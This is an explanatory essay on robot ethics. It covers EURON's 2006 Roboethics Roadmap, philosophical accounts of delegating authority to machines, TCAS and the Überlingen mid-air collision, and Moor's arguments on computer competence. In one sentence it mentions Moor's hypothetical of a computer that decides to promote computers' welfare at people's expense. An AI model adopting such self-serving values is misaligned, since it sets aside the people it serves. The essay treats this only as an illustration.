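# Delegating authority to robots: which decisions machines should make and how far they should influence people's lives

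## How European roboticists raised the question in 2006

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with the design, manufacture and use of robots. One of its central problems is which decisions people may delegate to a machine, on what conditions, and with what power to take them back. Engineers face this problem whenever they build a machine that chooses its own movements around people. Philosophers and lawyers face it too, because a decision about someone else's body, money or liberty ordinarily needs a person with the standing to make it. Influence is a related problem, because a robot can change how people feel and behave even if nobody has given it anything to decide.

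In June 2006, Habershon and Woods (2006) reported in *No sex please, robot, just clean the floor*, an article in Britain's Sunday Times, that a group of European roboticists was about to publish ethical guidance for the field. The journalists themselves asked, "How far should robots be allowed to influence people's lives?" A few lines later, they quoted Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, on a different question that readers could easily mistake for the same one: "The question is what authority are we going to delegate to these machines?" Arkin gave the example of force, lethal or otherwise.

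### The road to Genoa

The roboticists belonged to the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), which coordinated research, training and industrial contacts across the field. Their interest in ethics went back to the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held in Sanremo in January 2004. Scuola di Robotica, a non-profit association in Genoa, organised it under its president, the roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio. In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, Veruggio writes that he coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. The symposium's closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), lists Arkin in the American delegation and records that at the end of the final round table, Henrik Christensen, then EURON's coordinator, proposed a workshop.

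In 2005 EURON funded a project called the Roboethics Atelier, whose participants met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The organisers had chosen them for their part in earlier discussions of the subject, their openness to other cultures and their interest in applied ethics. *About Roboethics* (2006), which Scuola di Robotica sent out that April, describes the event as a week's workshop for scientists from robotics and the humanities. The European Union was funding a parallel project, ETHICBOTS, which its members presented at Genoa. *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011) lists "artificial system autonomy and accountability" among that project's themes, so delegation was under discussion at the time.

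The week produced the Roboethics Roadmap. EURON (2006) issued release 1.1 in July, a 42-page document for restricted circulation that drew on more than fifty scientists and technologists.

### What the newspaper promised and what EURON published

Habershon and Woods had announced a "code of ethics", due the following month. EURON declined to write one, explaining that the Roadmap "cannot be a Declaration of Principles" because the Atelier was not an institutional committee entitled to draw one up. The Roadmap instead offered a preliminary list of sensitive problems and invited parliaments, universities, ethics committees, industry and the mass media to work on it further. *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006) repeated the disclaimer in an academic journal that December. The roboticists had thus already taken the position that a week's meeting of experts had no authority to lay down the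 rules for robots.

The two accounts also covered different periods. The Sunday Times quoted Ian Pearson, a futurologist at the telecommunications company BT, who guessed that conscious machines would exist before 2020. EURON considered developments over about the next decade that researchers could infer from the robotics of the time, and set aside consciousness, free will and dignity in robots as premature.

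The confusion over whose ethics was at stake came partly from Veruggio himself. He told Habershon and Woods that there were two levels to manage, the ethics of the scientists who make robots and "the artificial ethics inside the robots". The Roadmap leaves out the second level. EURON gave its target as the human ethics of designers, manufacturers and users. Veruggio was blunter in a later article for The Engineer, writing that roboethics "is not the ethics of robots" because ethics requires a person with free will and the freedom to act, and robots have neither.

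In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) distinguished three meanings of "ethics in robotics": ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. He wanted all three handled together. The newspaper article touched on all three, and used a Steven Spielberg film to raise the question of whether androids as intelligent as humans should have equal rights. EURON considered only the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots.

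The reporters listed human control of robots, prevention of illegal use, protection of data, and identification and traceability as the key areas, and each of these does appear among the Roadmap's recommendations on humanoid robots. But the reporters presented the recommendations as a code, whereas EURON had addressed them to working groups in standards committees, which were to "study the possibility" of technical and legal rules.

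Christensen told the newspaper, "Security, safety and sex are the big concerns". That same month, a philosopher complained in the blog post *Ethical robots?* (2006) that a special report in the Economist had reduced the ethics of robotics to safety, legal responsibility and sex, leaving out ethics as a philosopher would understand it. The complaint also applies to part of the Roadmap, but the reader needs two or three terms to see which part.

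### Robots, and two kinds of autonomy

The Czech playwright Karel Čapek popularised the word "robot" in 1921, as Bill Gates recalled in *A Robot in Every Home*, and its meaning has remained loose since. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Robots advance, consumers stall*, Todd Jochem, who ran a company specialising in software for unmanned vehicles, gave what he called the classic definition: something that senses its environment, decides what to do, and then acts on that decision. That could include even a vending machine. For the ethical questions, it is better to define a robot somewhat more narrowly, as a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and acts physically on the world. This definition covers machines that can bump into a person, hold a person down or stand in the way, but not automated telephone operators, which the Monitor included among robotic technologies.

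Roboticists and moral philosophers use the word "autonomy" for different things. Robot autonomy is an engineering property, the degree to which a robot selects and carries out actions without a human directing each one. It does not imply consciousness or will. Capurro describes it as resting on rules and programmes that the robot's creators set up. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity and standing to govern his or her own life.

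EURON's Roadmap used "autonomy" in both senses. It listed "Autonomy and Individual Responsibility" among the principles of roboethics, next to informed consent and privacy, referring to the autonomy of persons. It also forecast that people would soon live alongside robots with "self knowledge and autonomy", but specified that it used these words in their engineering sense.

The growing autonomy of robots does not by itself show whether people are losing personal autonomy. A vacuum cleaner that plans its own route does not reduce its owner's control over his or her life. An assistive robot may increase that control, and EURON expected such machines to help many people live more independently. Suppose, however, that a son steers a camera on wheels around his mother's flat from another city. The machine has almost no robot autonomy, since he directs every movement, but it may considerably reduce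 her personal autonomy.

### What the Roadmap contains on authority

EURON divided robotics into eight fields, from humanoids to toys, and listed benefits, problems and recommendations for each. Most of the material relevant to authority is in the chapter on humanoids, which are robots with human-like bodies.

The argument there begins with the need for a robot that works among people to learn its physical surroundings, tell people from objects, and improve its own behaviour by trial and error. Its behaviour then depends on its experience as well as its design, and EURON concluded that it could, in some situations, act in ways its designers cannot predict. The same worry appears in the lists for intelligent homes, teams of networked robots and military machines. Habershon and Woods identified this as probably the greatest danger. Someone who delegates a decision to an assistant or a lawyer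 usually has some idea of how that person will decide, but their idea of how a learning machine will decide can go out of date while the machine is at work.

EURON's remedies were technical:

- operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy "when the correct robot behaviour is not guaranteed";
- hardware and software keys should prevent inappropriate or illegal use;
- a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, should document what the robot does;
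- robots should carry identification and serial numbers, as cars do.

EURON's Roadmap also lists a "feeling of subordination towards robots" among the psychological problems of humanoids, along with attachment, fear, and confusion between the real and the artificial. The science fiction writer Brian Aldiss had told Habershon and Woods that he hoped robots "would always be subordinate", although he expected people to rely on them deeply. EURON worried that people might instead come to feel subordinate to robots, even if nobody had given the robots authority. The Roadmap then gives a harsher warning that long before humanoids become conscious, if they ever do, they could be "an extraordinary tool used to control human beings", which would leave the power with whoever commands the robot.

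Delegation comes up by name only once. EURON observed that problems of delegation and accountability are part of everyone's daily life, since people already give machines responsibility for crucial aspects of their security and health. The next sentence turns to the precautionary principle, the rule that people should take measures against a threatened harm even before science has fully established its causes. That rule is about risk and has no bearing on whether a decision should have been handed over in the first place.

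The same gap appears in the individual fields, and the Roadmap never lists which decisions a robot may or may not make. EURON foresaw houses that would look after heating, food, safety, health care and elderly residents. It recommended better safety standards, attention to privacy in legislation, and monitoring of the mental health of lonely people in such homes. The Roadmap doesn't address whether the house may keep its front door locked when a confused resident wants to go out at two in the morning. For surgical robots, EURON recommended high reliability and a joint committee with bioethicists. For military robots, it recommended public debate, critical thinking among the scientists, and working groups on compliance with international regulations.

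The recommendation on limiting autonomy comes closest to a rule, but it depends entirely on the phrase "correct robot behaviour". Correct behaviour is easy to define for a machine that washes floors. When a patient refuses a medicine and a robot must either accept the refusal or call a nurse, people would disagree about which response is correct, and reliability testing could not settle the disagreement. Read strictly, the recommendation would also place no limit on the decisions a dependable robot could make.

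EURON had set out to list problems, so it would be unfair to fault it for not solving them. It noted that robotics had not yet had to deal with practical ethical cases. When South Korea was reportedly drafting an ethical charter for robots, Veruggio said in The Engineer that a charter should contain answers, and that roboethics was still "identifying the real questions".

### The machines of 2006 and their successors

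The robots that people met in 2006 gave little reason to treat the question as urgent. Habershon and Woods wrote that the most common consumer robots in Britain were self-guided cleaners such as the Scooba, lawnmowers such as the Robomow and toys such as Robosapien. According to EURON, Sony had sold more than 150,000 Aibo robot dogs since May 1999, at more than $2,000 each. A United Nations survey forecast that about 4.1 million domestic robots would be in use by the end of 2007, most of them vacuum cleaners. That figure, which reflects what the industry expected, comes from an Associated Press report quoted in the blog post *I, For One, Welcome Our New Robot Underlings*.

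On 11 July 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the da Vinci system, which EURON called the first completely robotic surgery device, and surgeons at Guy's and St Thomas' in London had operated with it. The surgeon makes the decisions and works at a console, and the da Vinci's instruments reproduce the surgeon's hand movements. Arkin's question about authority was therefore mostly about future robots. In 2006, the household robots that chose their own actions were choosing which patch of carpet or lawn to cover, and surgical robots, with a patient's life at stake, did as the surgeon directed.

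The arrangement has since weakened. By the early 2020s more than three million robots were working in factories, according to an International Federation of Robotics figure cited by The Economist. Millions more were moving goods around warehouses, cleaning homes, mowing lawns and helping surgeons, and some had begun to make deliveries by land and air. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. In a 2021 publication the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, described a robot that uses cameras and artificial intelligence to take nasal swabs, and expected surgical robots to start giving surgeons feedback during operations.

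Household robots have developed more slowly than forecasters in 2006 thought they might. Habershon and Woods reported that descendants of Honda's walking robot Asimo could be doing everyday chores and helping to care for the elderly in as little as twenty years, that is, by now. In the early 2020s The Economist's list of domestic work still included only cleaning and mowing. The bigger change is in the street, where pedestrians have no say in whether a delivery robot or driverless car comes round the corner, or in how it decides to pass them, while a household can choose its robot vacuum cleaner and switch it off.

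### Deciding and influencing

Arkin used the word "delegate", which requires somebody to hold a power to decide, pass it to the machine and be able to take it back. The journalists, Habershon and Woods, used the word "influence", which requires no such transfer. They closed their article with the roboticists' reply to critics who thought intelligent robots were a long way off. The reply was that machines already have a surprising influence over people's lives, and the example was the internet, to which nobody had delegated authority.

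The Roadmap's recommendations also treated robots' decisions and their influence on people separately, although EURON did not remark on it. For unpredictable machines, it wanted keys, recorders and limits on autonomy. For toys, it feared that children would confuse the real with the imaginary, and it wanted psychologists to monitor the effects. Restricting what a robot dog can do on its own does not in itself weaken a child's attachment to it, because the attachment never depended on the dog's power to decide anything. A robot's body may strengthen that attachment, since people react differently to objects in physical space than to objects on screens, according to the OECD. A robot's decisions can also affect people it does not influence at all. For example, a driverless car may determine whether a cyclist gets home safely, even if the cyclist never notices the car.

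The 2006 question therefore has two parts. The first is what robots may decide. An answer has to specify which decisions, under what conditions, and who is entitled to delegate them. The second is how robots may affect people when they decide nothing. In that case, there is no delegated power to refuse or withdraw, so any limits have to apply to how designers build the machine, what its owners use it for, and what the people around it understand about both.

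## What it means to give a machine authority

When Arkin asked what authority people would delegate to robots, he assumed that a person can hand authority to a machine. Whether that is true depends on what the word means. In ordinary English, authority can mean expertise, which lets an eminent heart surgeon tell people only what is true about hearts, or the right to direct people, which lets the council that runs a car park tell them where to leave their cars.

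### Orders, expert advice and force

Philosophers call a surgeon a theoretical authority and a council a practical authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority's judgement is a reason to believe something, whereas a practical authority's directives are reasons to act. A patient whose doctor diagnoses an infection has a reason to believe she has one, but she may still decide to leave it untreated. A clerk whose manager puts him on the early shift has a reason to turn up at six, even if he thinks the early shift is pointless.

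The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of how such an order works. The order gives the clerk a reason to do as the manager directs because the manager issued it, whatever its content. It also excludes some of the reasons he would otherwise have acted on. Raz called this combination a pre-emptive reason, because it replaces other reasons instead of being weighed against them. Raz thought that a clerk who simply weighed the order against his reasons for coming in late would have misunderstood what an order is. The clerk may still think the late shift makes more sense, as long as he does not act on that thought.

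An authority's directive replaces only some of a person's own reasons for acting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's directive excludes an employee's view that some other task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Some philosophers reject the idea of replacement and treat directives as especially strong reasons. The disagreement matters in practice when time is short, because a person given even a very strong reason must still check whether something outweighs it.

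Practical authority is the standing to give others directives that they are to follow instead of weighing the reasons themselves. Raz had a separate test for when anyone really has this standing, which depends on whether people do better by following the directives than by judging for themselves.

Power is the ability to make people comply, and someone can have it without authority, as a mugger does over his victim. A referee whom the players ignore still has authority but very little power. Philosophers also speak of de facto authority, which a government has when it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them believe, rightly or wrongly, that it has the right to rule. Influence is the broadest of these notions, since it covers any effect on what people believe, want or do. Orders and threats influence people when they work, and so does a robot dog that makes its owner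 feel less lonely.

### Whether a machine can decide anything

*Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) rebuts the objection that people make all the decisions and merely use machines to carry them out. The philosopher James Moor was writing about computers in general, but his argument applies equally to the computer inside a robot.

Moor distinguished two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense it means only arriving at a choice, as when someone picks any card during a card trick. In the broad sense it includes looking into the options and evaluating them first. Moor argued that computers can decide in the broad sense, though a sceptic might say they decide only in the narrow one, much as a tossed coin does. His example was Arthur Samuel's program for playing draughts, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a weighted formula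 based on features of the board, and adjusted the weights by playing many games. It improved until it beat a human champion. Moor considered this a paradigm of decision making. He also rejected the idea that deciding has to be conscious, since a driver in heavy traffic can make many complicated decisions while thinking about something else.

The remaining objection is that people are using the machine, so the decision must be theirs. Moor replied that this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. By "power" he meant being in the appropriate situation and having the authority to decide, which is closer to an entitlement than to the power a mugger has. Many people have the ability to make an American president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters use the president to make decisions, but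 that doesn't mean the president makes none. Moor argued that people can likewise give a computer the power to make decisions that it has the ability to make.

The reply defeats the objection, but the comparison with a president is imperfect. A president answers to voters, courts and Congress, while Moor himself accepted that the computers he had in mind cause their decisions without being legally or morally responsible for them. He still insisted on the word "decisions". He wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control", and he thought that any other description led people to underestimate how much control they were giving up.

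### What a delegation contains

The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone defined delegation broadly in *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems* (1998). In their sense, one agent delegates to another whenever it includes the other's action in its own plan. They graded delegation by how the first agent obtains that action.

A junction used by driverless cars can illustrate all three grades of delegation. In weak delegation, a cyclist rides across because the cars always brake, relying on something they would do anyway. In mild delegation, a pedestrian steps off the kerb to make a car brake, without any agreement. Strict delegation requires a request and its acceptance, as when a passenger books a journey. The car "accepts" the booking only in the sense that engineers have built it to take on the task, but the passenger has given it a job and can cancel.

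Arkin's question concerns only delegation in the strict sense, where someone gives another agent the power to decide or act on their behalf within set limits and can take that power back. The cyclist has given the cars no such power.

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguished closed delegation, in which the delegator specifies the task in detail, from open delegation, in which the delegator sets a goal and leaves the other agent to work out how to reach it. A caretaker who tells a robot to lock the east door at ten o'clock is using closed delegation. If the caretaker instead tells it to have the building empty by ten, the delegation is open, and the robot must make decisions the caretaker may never have thought about, such as what to do with a man asleep in the toilets. The more open the goal, the more the delegator depends on predicting how the machine will pursue it, but EURON warned that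 learning robots might act in ways their designers could not predict.

A full description of a delegation includes who delegates authority, to which machine, over whom, within what scope, and how the delegator can withdraw it. The scope is the decisions, people and circumstances that the delegation covers. Withdrawal can be pressing a button in the middle of a task or cancelling a contract a year later, and these protect people very differently.

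People most often overlook whom a delegated decision affects. A woman who lets a machine run the heating in a flat where she lives alone has delegated a decision about herself. A hospital that buys a robot to decide which ward gets its medicines first has delegated a decision about its patients, who cannot override the robot and may not know that it sets the order. Talk of "our" delegating authority to robots, as in Arkin's question, hides this difference, because the people who delegate may be entirely different from those who live with the results.

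### Thermostats, satellite navigators, doors and guards

A thermostat decides only in Moor's narrow sense. It compares the temperature with a setting and switches the boiler on or off. The task is closed, the householder can change the setting at any time, and the thermostat directs nobody. If one flatmate sets it to 16 degrees and another is cold, their disagreement is about the first flatmate's authority over the heating.

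A satellite navigator compares routes before it selects one, so it comes closer to deciding in the broad sense. Although it phrases its directions as commands, a driver who hears "turn left" and drives straight on has not disobeyed anyone. At most, the device works like a theoretical authority, giving the driver reason to believe that the left turn is quicker. If a haulage company orders its drivers to take whatever route the device selects, a driver who knows a prettier road has a reason not to take it, but that reason comes from the company.

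A door that locks itself has power but no authority, because it stops people from leaving without giving them a reason to stay. Someone who climbs out of the window has not disobeyed the door, although he may have broken a rule that the building's owner was entitled to make. The owner delegated the locking, but it also affects other people, such as a cleaner who is locked in while working late.

Suppose a robot guard tells a visitor to leave a shopping centre. The owner of private premises can ordinarily withdraw a visitor's permission to be there, which gives the visitor a duty to leave. Philosophers call this kind of ability a normative power, meaning the ability to change people's rights and duties by following a recognised procedure. If the owner has decided that everyone must leave at ten, the robot only delivers the message, as a recorded announcement would. But if the owner has left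 the robot to work out who is behaving suspiciously, its calculation determines which visitors lose their permission. This is an open delegation of a decision about other people, who have had no part in the delegation.

The same robot might go out on to the public pavement and tell a passer-by to move along. Its owner has no right to clear the pavement, and people can't delegate powers they don't have. The passer-by may still leave out of politeness or fright, in which case the robot has influenced her, or because it is blocking her way, in which case it has used power. If passers-by generally obeyed such robots because they believed the robots were entitled to give orders, the robots would have de facto authority, but experiments on whether people obey robots can't show whether they should.

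A passer-by can have a duty not to interfere with a machine without having a duty to obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these two duties and notes that foreign governments can have a duty not to interfere with a legitimate state without having to obey it. Similarly, a pedestrian should not kick over a delivery robot, but she does not have to follow its instructions.

### How TCAS issues an order

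Pilots have to follow the directives of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) within seconds, even against a human being's instruction. TCAS is a device on board an aircraft that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. International rules call it ACAS, for airborne collision avoidance system. TCAS is not a robot in the full sense, because the pilots carry out the manoeuvre, so its authority is easier to examine separately from physical power.

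*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, describes the system. Each unit sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with data such as their altitude. The unit uses the replies to calculate where the other aircraft are heading, and every second it recalculates the time left until the closest point of approach. At cruising altitude, it issues a traffic advisory if the aircraft are on course to pass too close and that time falls below 48 seconds. The pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft.

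Below 35 seconds, the unit issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". A green arc on the vertical speed dial marks the rate the pilots should fly, and a red arc marks the rates they should avoid. The unit calculates the advisory on the assumption that the pilots will start to respond within five seconds. If both aircraft carry TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

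This coordination makes it risky for a crew to decide for itself whether to follow an advisory. "Climb" is the right instruction for one aircraft partly because the other is about to descend. A pilot who looks out of the window and decides to descend instead may be choosing the manoeuvre the other crew has just begun.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with sixty passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, and the air traffic centre in Zurich was controlling them. One controller was working there while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years.

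At 21:34:42 Universal Time, both crews received a traffic advisory. Seven seconds later the controller, who had noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the prescribed distance apart, told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. They had just begun when, at 21:34:56, their TCAS issued "climb, climb". At the same moment the Boeing's TCAS issued "descend, descend", and its pilots followed the advisory.

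The Tupolev's voice recorder captured the argument. The copilot, who had no official function on that flight, said of TCAS, "It says climb." The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked whether to descend. The controller interrupted to repeat his instruction, and the crew acknowledged it. No crew had yet told him about an advisory, and no automatic link sent advisories to the ground. The Boeing's pilots reported their descent at 21:35:19, as soon as the radio channel was free. At 21:35:24 the Tupolev's TCAS issued "increase climb", and again only the copilot remarked on it. Eight seconds later the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

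Raz's account explains how an order affects a person's own reasons. It doesn't settle which of two conflicting orders a person should follow, which was the Tupolev crew's problem. They needed a single rule for whether to follow the machine or the controller, but the documents in force contained several.

In its operating procedures, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, described ACAS information as an aid to pilots and stated that nothing in the procedures should stop them from exercising "their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. TCAS's manufacturer presented it as a backup to air traffic control, but also instructed pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance unless they invoked emergency authority. In the Tupolev's operations manual, visual observation and correct execution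 of the controller's instructions came first, and the table of responses to TCAS was headed "Recommendation to the crew", but the manual also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory.

ICAO (2002), a letter to governments dated 30 August 2002, reproduced clearer training guidance from August 1997, under which pilots who received conflicting instructions should follow the resolution advisory. But the guidance concerned training, and the operating procedures still left the choice to the pilot. The BFU named the controller's late reaction and the crew's descent against the advisory as immediate causes of the accident. It included rules on TCAS that were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory" among the systemic causes. The advisory was closer to expert information in some of these documents and an order in others.

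### The rule that ICAO wrote afterwards

ICAO changed the procedures in 2003, while the German investigation was still under way. The formal reason was a near collision over Japan on 31 January 2001 that injured passengers and crew. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) noted that in both that case and Überlingen, a controller had issued an instruction that conflicted with an advisory, and a crew had flown in the opposite direction to the advisory.

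The amended procedures in ICAO (2003) require pilots to respond to a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite sense. Stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over the advisory. In a note, ICAO cautions pilots that the aircraft they can see may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and that what they see may mislead them, particularly at night.

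ICAO gave two reasons for the ranking. A controller may not know that TCAS has issued an advisory, and the advisories in two equipped aircraft complement each other. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported a third reason in an article about a safety notice to pilots: TCAS updates its information faster and more accurately than the controller's radar, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

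The amended rule has the structure that Raz described. The advisory replaces the controller's instruction and the pilot's own reading of the traffic as reasons for choosing a direction, but the danger of hitting a mountain remains a reason. The advisory covers only vertical manoeuvres in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision. When TCAS announces "clear of conflict", the pilots return to the controller's clearance. The passengers, whose lives depend on this arrangement, have delegated nothing to the device and may never have heard of it.

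### Whose authority it is

One could conclude that TCAS now has authority over pilots. No person, at ICAO or elsewhere, chooses the manoeuvre before the system announces it. Unlike a recorded announcement, TCAS therefore does more than repeat a decision somebody has already made. Its advisories also restrict controllers. According to ICAO, once a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports returning to the clearance.

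The pilots' duty nevertheless comes from the rule. In 2003 ICAO made that duty much clearer by rewording the rule, without altering any equipment. ICAO has since allowed for a successor, ACAS X, which it expects to reduce near mid-air collisions by about 20 per cent and produce fewer unnecessary alerts. Because ACAS X displays its advisories in the same way, ICAO foresaw no need to amend the operating procedures. An airline can therefore replace the machine that selects the manoeuvre without changing the pilots' duty to follow it.

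Pre-emption alone does not show that a machine has authority, because people also let ordinary instruments replace their own judgement. A pilot flying in cloud trusts the altimeter over his own sense of whether the aircraft is sinking, but the altimeter is not giving him orders.

Stephen Darwall, a critic of Raz, argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that directives replace other reasons because genuine authority makes people accountable for complying. On this view, a practical authority is someone entitled to demand obedience and hold others to account for refusing. TCAS can do neither. A crew that ignores an advisory has to explain itself to its airline and its national aviation authority, and the device cannot excuse the crew or accept an apology. Darwall's account is contested, and Star and Delmas (2011) side with Raz on what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism.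 But the argument from the change of rule and the change of machine leads to the same answer without depending on Darwall.

The rule-makers are best described as holding the practical authority and delegating to TCAS the choice of what their directive will be in each encounter. In Moor's terms, TCAS has both the ability and the power to decide, but it gets that power from people who already had the standing to direct pilots. For any machine that gives orders, it therefore makes sense to ask whose rule makes the orders binding, and whether that person or body had authority over the people receiving them.

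Another question is how much the machine decided. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when it had only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. Somebody in the company had chosen both the percentage and the criterion, and an employee who wanted to challenge either would have to find out who.

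## The argument that the more competent decider should decide

One reason for ranking TCAS above an air traffic controller is that the device has fresher information about where the aircraft are. People likewise argue that robots should drive cars or inspect bridges because they would do it better. The general argument is that the person or machine that makes a certain kind of decision most competently should be the one to make it. Moor's 1979 paper is an early defence of a cautious version of this argument, and it also describes cases in which the less competent decider should decide.

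### How to find out whether a machine is competent

Moor defined competence as the ability to perform at a given level. He argued that a computer's level in any intellectual activity is a matter of fact that people can gather evidence about, and that for most activities nobody yet knew whether computers would one day equal human beings. He therefore disagreed with the artificial intelligence researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had predicted in 1958 that machines would match the range of the human mind "in the visible future". He also disagreed with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor pointed to DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. It rivalled the best human experts on certain families of molecules but did no better than a novice in most of chemistry.

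DENDRAL's uneven performance is a good reason to judge competence separately for each kind of decision. A robot's skill at steering around furniture is no evidence that it can tell a sleeping person from an unconscious one.

Moor judged computers against the people who would otherwise decide, not against perfection. For example, mathematicians have proved that no computer can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, but people can't do it either.

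Moor described two main kinds of evidence of competence. Some decisions have clear standards, so anyone can judge afterwards whether they were right or wrong. In betting on horses, for example, how often a gambler picks winners matters much more than whether he can explain his choices. The evidence to look for is therefore a long record of results. Samuel's draughts program had beaten a champion, but Moor wanted to see many games against a variety of opponents before he would call it competent.

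Other decisions have fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, but a colleague can ask her to justify individual grades and judge her reasons. Moor thought computers could pass this kind of test too. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, requested laboratory results and information about the patient's allergies, kidneys and liver, then applied more than 200 rules. It could explain why it needed a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted 75 per cent of its recommendations. That figure was not an exact measure of accuracy, since experts sometimes disagreed about the right treatment, but a doctor could still check the program's reasoning in a particular case.

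This test is less reliable for some robots than for MYCIN, whose explanations cited the rules that had produced its advice. A robot that has learned from millions of examples may need a separate program to produce its explanations, and a persuasive explanation would then be evidence mainly about that program.

Moor also considered whether judging a machine's competence requires inspecting its internal workings. He thought that in principle it does not, because people judge one another's competence without looking inside anyone's head. But he thought inspection was useful in practice, because a program that generally performs well may contain hidden bugs. He saw little point in asking whether a computer decides the way a person would, since a machine that is better than people at something probably does it differently.

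### Why Moor did not always choose the better decider

According to Moor, people who use a computer to make decisions have a continuing responsibility to ask what the computer's competence is and how it has been demonstrated. They should also ask why, given their basic goals and values, a computer is a better choice than a person in that situation. He expected economic pressure to tempt them to skip these questions.

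The question about values is separate from the question about competence because other considerations sometimes outweigh competence. One plausible maxim Moor tested was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that told them which shoe to put on first would make life worse even if it chose well. But if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many lives, Moor thought there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if people wanted to make those decisions themselves.

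Moor wrote about what "humans" would like, which blurs the difference between a doctor who wants to keep making diagnoses and a patient who wants to choose her own treatment. Saving lives seems a good enough reason to disappoint the doctor, but much less clearly a good enough reason to overrule the patient, since the life is hers.

Another maxim was that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Moor rejected this because some work, such as certain kinds of factory work and long space flights, is so boring, slow or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence. A robot sent into a burning chemical plant may overlook a leak that an engineer would have spotted, but sending it spares the engineer from breathing the fumes. Moor also rejected the maxim that people must always be able to override a computer.

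So the simple version of the argument is wrong on Moor's own view. The person should keep the decision about the shoes, however good the computer is, and the robot should go into the fire even though the engineer is more competent. Moor defended the broader rule that people should use whichever decider best promotes their values.

### The one decision Moor reserved for people

That rule takes people's values as given, and Moor concluded that computers must never decide what those basic values are or what priority each should have. His examples of basic values were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and seeking truth and understanding. People judge all other decisions by these values, and by definition there are no more basic values to judge them by. Moor imagined a computer that decided to promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people. He thought the prohibition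 would rule out very little, since people rarely change their basic values.

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Deborah Johnson (2025), who works on the ethics of computing, suggests that this prohibition is impossible to keep because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined with computer decision making.

A driverless car behind a cyclist in a narrow street, for example, has to decide how long to wait and how much room to leave when it overtakes. These decisions weigh the passenger's time against the cyclist's safety, even though overtaking may seem to be only a means of getting the passenger across town. Engineers may have written that weighting into the software as a number, or the car may have learned it by imitating human drivers.

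Moor's favourite example, Samuel's draughts program, hides the problem because winning was the program's only goal. The program could adjust its weights without changing anyone's values, and a set of weights that won more games was better. Traffic has no equivalent of winning. Two cars might weigh delay and danger differently, and a complete list of their journey times and accidents would not show which had the better weights until somebody decided how many minutes a given risk was worth.

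Moor has a partial defence. His examples are of computers changing people's ultimate norms, and a car that applies a priority set by its engineers does not change those norms. But Moor explicitly said that computers must not decide priorities either. If the car learned from examples how to balance delay against danger, possibly nobody chose that balance or even knows what it is. Taken literally, the prohibition would then exclude much of what learning robots do, and Moor would be wrong that it rules out very little.

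The distinction between means and ends is therefore a poor way to separate the decisions a machine may make from those it may not, because nearly every practical decision involves both. It is more useful for judging how people delegate. A city could require a taxi company to state how much room its cars leave for cyclists, measure the gaps on a few thousand real journeys, and order the company to increase them. People would then still be setting the priority, even if a car first learned it from examples. If nobody can say what balance the cars strike, or nobody can change it, the machine has in effect decided a question of value.

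### What it costs to demonstrate competence

Even where the standards are clear, a record can take a very long time to build, especially if failures are rare and serious. Suppose a hospital tests a robot that lifts patients out of bed, and it completes *n* lifts without dropping anyone. If the true chance of a drop on each lift is *p*, and the lifts are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no drops at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that the test has not ruled out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

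(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

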